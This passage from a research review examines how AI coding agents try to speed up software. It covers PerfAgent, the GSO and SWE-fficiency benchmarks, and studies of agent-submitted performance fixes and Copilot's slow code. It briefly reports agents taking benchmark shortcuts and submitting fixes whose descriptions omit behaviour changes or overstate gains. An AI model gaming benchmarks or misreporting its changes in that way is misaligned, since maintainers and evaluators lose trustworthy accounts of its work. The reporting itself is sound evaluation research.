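Deng and colleagues identify three ways agents fail on large projects. The most basic is missing the real bottleneck. Many Python libraries do their heavy computation in compiled languages such as C, underneath several layers of Python. Agents often skip profiling (recording where a program spends its time) or use Python's built-in profiler, which covers only the Python layers. They then optimise code that has little effect on the program's speed.

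Shetty and colleagues describe an agent that tried to speed up a function in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, by adding a replacement written in Python. An expert had optimised the same function by rewriting the compiled code underneath. Another agent only added compiler optimisation flags to an image library that already used optimised builds.

Agents also stop too early. In GSO's first experiments, three quarters of the runs ended within 100 steps, although at least 200 were available. Cui and colleagues found signs of the same problem. After an agent stopped, they had it summarise what it had tried, then gave the summary and the modified code to a fresh session. The second session made the program faster in all eight trials, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. The researchers didn't test whether a longer first session would have done as well, so the benefit may come from the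 extra time rather than the handover.

The third failure is that agents tend to test only the script they are trying to speed up. Large speedups often need complicated changes to code that the rest of the project relies on, so a patch can make that script faster while introducing errors elsewhere.

PerfAgent, the system that Deng and colleagues built, addresses each failure. Before the agent starts, a profiler samples the running program 100 times a second, including its compiled code, and a language model briefly summarises the results. When the agent submits a patch, the system rebuilds the project and runs the tests that the changed code could affect. If the patch passes, the system times it, profiles the program again and prompts the agent to continue. The agent can submit up to five patches, and the system keeps the fastest correct one.

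One GSO task was to speed up a NumPy function that replaces text in every element of an array. The agent's first two patches added fast paths for common cases and reached speedups of 1.40 and 2.36. The new profiles showed that most of the time was still spent creating a separate object for each element, which no change at that level could avoid. The agent then wrote a dedicated routine in C, which raised the speedup to 5.56. Another profile showed time spent measuring string lengths repeatedly, and removing the repeated measurements raised the speedup to 5.87. The fifth patch was slightly slower, so the system kept the fourth.

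The table shows how often GPT-5.1 matched the expert with different kinds of help, after deductions for shortcuts. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, and Deng and colleagues scored it with GSO's 95% rule.

| Set-up | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a standard agent | 19.6% | 26% |
| Up to five patches, with timings | 29.4% | 46% |
| Five patches, timings and test results | 20.6% | 46% |
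| Five patches, timings and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent (timings, tests and profiles) | 39.2% | 74% |

PerfAgent doubled the standard agent's score on GSO, but the profiler accounts for only part of the gain. OpenHands is different agent software, and repeated attempts with only timings already raised the score to 29.4%. Adding profiles and test results to those attempts raised scores by another ten percentage points on GSO and 28 on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Oddly, adding test results alone lowered the GSO score by nine points. They may have made the agent more cautious, but with one run on 102 tasks, the drop could also be partly due to chance.

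Giving the agent the profiler's results worked much better than telling it how to use the profiler. With instructions alone, the agent matched the expert on 16.7% of GSO tasks, fewer than the standard agent did.

Deng and colleagues also compared PerfAgent with five separate runs of OpenHands, using the benchmark's hidden tests to pick the best patch. On GSO, the five runs scored 26.5% and cost $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent scored 39.2% and cost $2.88. This is good evidence that feedback improved results more than extra attempts did. On SWE-fficiency-Lite the scores were much closer, at 68% and 74%, though PerfAgent cost less than half as much.

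Every set-up scored higher on SWE-fficiency-Lite than on GSO, partly because SWE-fficiency-Lite times patches on the same script that the agent has been trying to speed up. Its tasks also involved simpler changes. The experts' median patch was 20 lines long, compared with 140 on GSO, and 12% of the tasks involved compiled languages, compared with 59% on GSO. PerfAgent matched the expert on half of the GSO tasks that needed only Python, but on just under a third of the others.

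### An expert's change is a floor

An expert's speedup is a lower bound on what the best possible patch could achieve, although Sarıkayak and colleagues call the experts' results "a challenging upper bound for future systems". The programmers had other work to do and could stop when the code was fast enough. They also had to keep it readable and make it work on many kinds of computer. In seven of SWE-Opt's 102 tasks, the expert's change had no reliable effect on running time, so any reliable speedup would beat it.

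GSO's score can't show how often agents do better than the expert, because a patch that reaches 95% of the expert's speedup and one that reaches 300% both count as a success. SWE-fficiency's original score is higher for larger speedups, but it averages them with the failures.

Some evidence suggests that agents can beat the experts on a particular workload. By the fifth round on GSO, PerfAgent's patches had a harmonic mean speedup of 6.4 on the scripts the agent could see, compared with the experts' median of 2.43. These are different kinds of average and may not cover the same inputs, and some patches used shortcuts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many patches were faster than the expert's on the visible script. Only 39.2% of the patches matched the expert on the hidden tests without a shortcut, so much of the extra speed did not carry over to other inputs.

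AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication kernel is a clearer case of AI beating expert work, since it replaced code that Google's engineers had tuned for a heavily used system. AlphaEvolve found the kernel through a long search that scored every attempt, a setup that most programmers asking an agent for help don't have.

### Performance fixes that nobody measured

The maintainers of real projects often accept or reject a patch without timing it, whereas benchmarks time every patch. Qi and colleagues studied performance fixes that six coding agents, including Copilot, Codex and Claude Code, had submitted to open-source projects by October 2025. A text filter and three language models narrowed 71,677 submissions of all kinds to 1,613 likely performance fixes, and the researchers confirmed 1,262 of these by hand, from 582 projects. By October 2025, the projects had closed 1,105 of the confirmed fixes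 and merged 57% of those into their code.

About one in six fixes included a speed measurement in the description (15% of the merged fixes and 20% of the rejected ones). Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejections, and 61% of the rejections had no stated reason.

How often a project had merged agents' earlier submissions predicted whether it would merge a performance fix much better than the evidence for the fix did. Projects that had merged at most 40% of those submissions merged 33% of the performance fixes, while projects that had merged more than 90% merged 84%. One project's owner merged a Codex fix in four minutes. The fix was supposed to store an audio display's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it, but the new code never set the value it used to check whether the stored data was up to date, so the program usually still recomputed everything.

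Qi and colleagues then ran two groups of fixes themselves: rejected fixes that came with a measurement, and merged fixes that changed a test and were practical to run.

| Result | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Met the researchers' standard | 6 | 18 |
| Faster, but by too little | 4 | 3 |
| No clear gain, slower or broken | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 23 | 30 |

The researchers tested rejected and merged fixes by different standards, so the columns do not show that maintainers are good at picking the faster fixes. A rejected fix had to deliver at least half of its claimed improvement in three runs. A merged fix had to make the code at least 5% faster over 12 runs and reach its claimed figure if it had one, which only ten of the 30 did. For 16 of the rejected fixes, the AI agent that ran the tests also had to invent the workload, so some good fixes may have failed on unsuitable inputs.

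Some results depended heavily on the choice of workload. One merged fix replaced a linear search with a binary search, which was 9% slower than the linear search on the four keys in the fix's own test but 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys. The new search also failed to find a key if the program had inserted the keys in descending order. In all, 14 of the 30 merged fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention.

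The tests that came with the merged fixes were little help in judging speed. Of the 28 test sets that would run on the old code, 17 passed there too, so they could not have detected the improvement. A rejected fix in the same study included a speed test that allowed 100 ms for a function that had taken 0.041 ms before the change, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

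### Judging speed by reading

Without a measurement, a reviewer has to judge speed by reading the code. This works best when the reviewer knows how people use the program. In one case from Qi and colleagues' study, Copilot cut a module's load time from about 170 ms to 13 ms by postponing some slow imports until the first command. A benchmark of the loading step alone would have shown a 13-fold speedup, but a maintainer rejected the change because every session includes that command anyway, so users would wait just as long.

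Reading is less reliable for working out why a program is slow. *Assessing the Performance of AI-Generated Code* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Copilot's first suggestions with the reference solutions in HumanEval and MBPP. About a quarter of the suggestions that passed the tests took over 20% longer than the reference (31 of 134 on HumanEval and 226 of 856 on MBPP), even though HumanEval's references are often slow themselves. The researchers timed the programs by repeating the existing tests, whose inputs are mostly small, so the figures are weak evidence about large inputs. Copilot now uses much newer models.

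Two of the researchers then read the slow programs and sorted the causes into four groups.

| Cause | Example from Copilot's code |
|---|---|
| Inefficient function calls | Making a random decimal and converting it to a whole number, instead of asking for a whole number |
| Inefficient loops | Sorting the rows of a table by comparing neighbours |
| Inefficient algorithms | Adding up an evenly spaced series term by term, instead of using the formula |
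| Poor use of the language | Calculating the size of a complex number by hand, instead of calling the built-in function |

The row-sorting program is a bubble sort that also needlessly adds up both rows again for every comparison. For 1,000 rows, it makes 499,500 comparisons and calculates 999,000 row totals. Python's built-in sort needs to calculate only 1,000 totals, one per row.

Other diagnoses are less convincing. The researchers list one function under "excessive recursion", meaning that it calls itself too many times. The function checks whether x is a power of n by repeatedly dividing x by n. For n = 2 and x around a billion, it calls itself only about 30 times, which isn't excessive. If n is 1 and x is larger, it never reaches an answer and Python stops it with an error, but that is a bug rather than slowness. The two readers agreed closely on the causes, but their agreement doesn't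 confirm that those features slowed the programs down. To test that, the researchers would have had to change each feature and time the program again.

A general request for efficient code reduced the number of slow programs Copilot wrote from 31 to 18 on HumanEval and from 226 to 174 on MBPP. Prompts that warned against the specific problems found earlier reduced the numbers further, to 14 and 168. Some of that last improvement may be luck, since the researchers used these prompts on programs they had already identified as faulty, and a fresh sample would sometimes have been faster anyway.

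Language models can make the same mistakes when they read code as when they write it. One of Copilot's slow programs found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, the method that GPT-5 mini chose over division in Mokhova and colleagues' study.

Qi and colleagues gave a Claude Opus model a harder reading task. They showed it 40 pairs of performance fixes and asked which fix in each pair it would merge. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, usually because the code was easier to read or the claims in its description were more modest. Some of these public projects may have been in the model's training data. The result is evidence that the model can recognise the fixes people accept, but that is a different skill from recognising the faster program, since nine of the 30 merged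 fixes that the researchers ran brought no clear gain.
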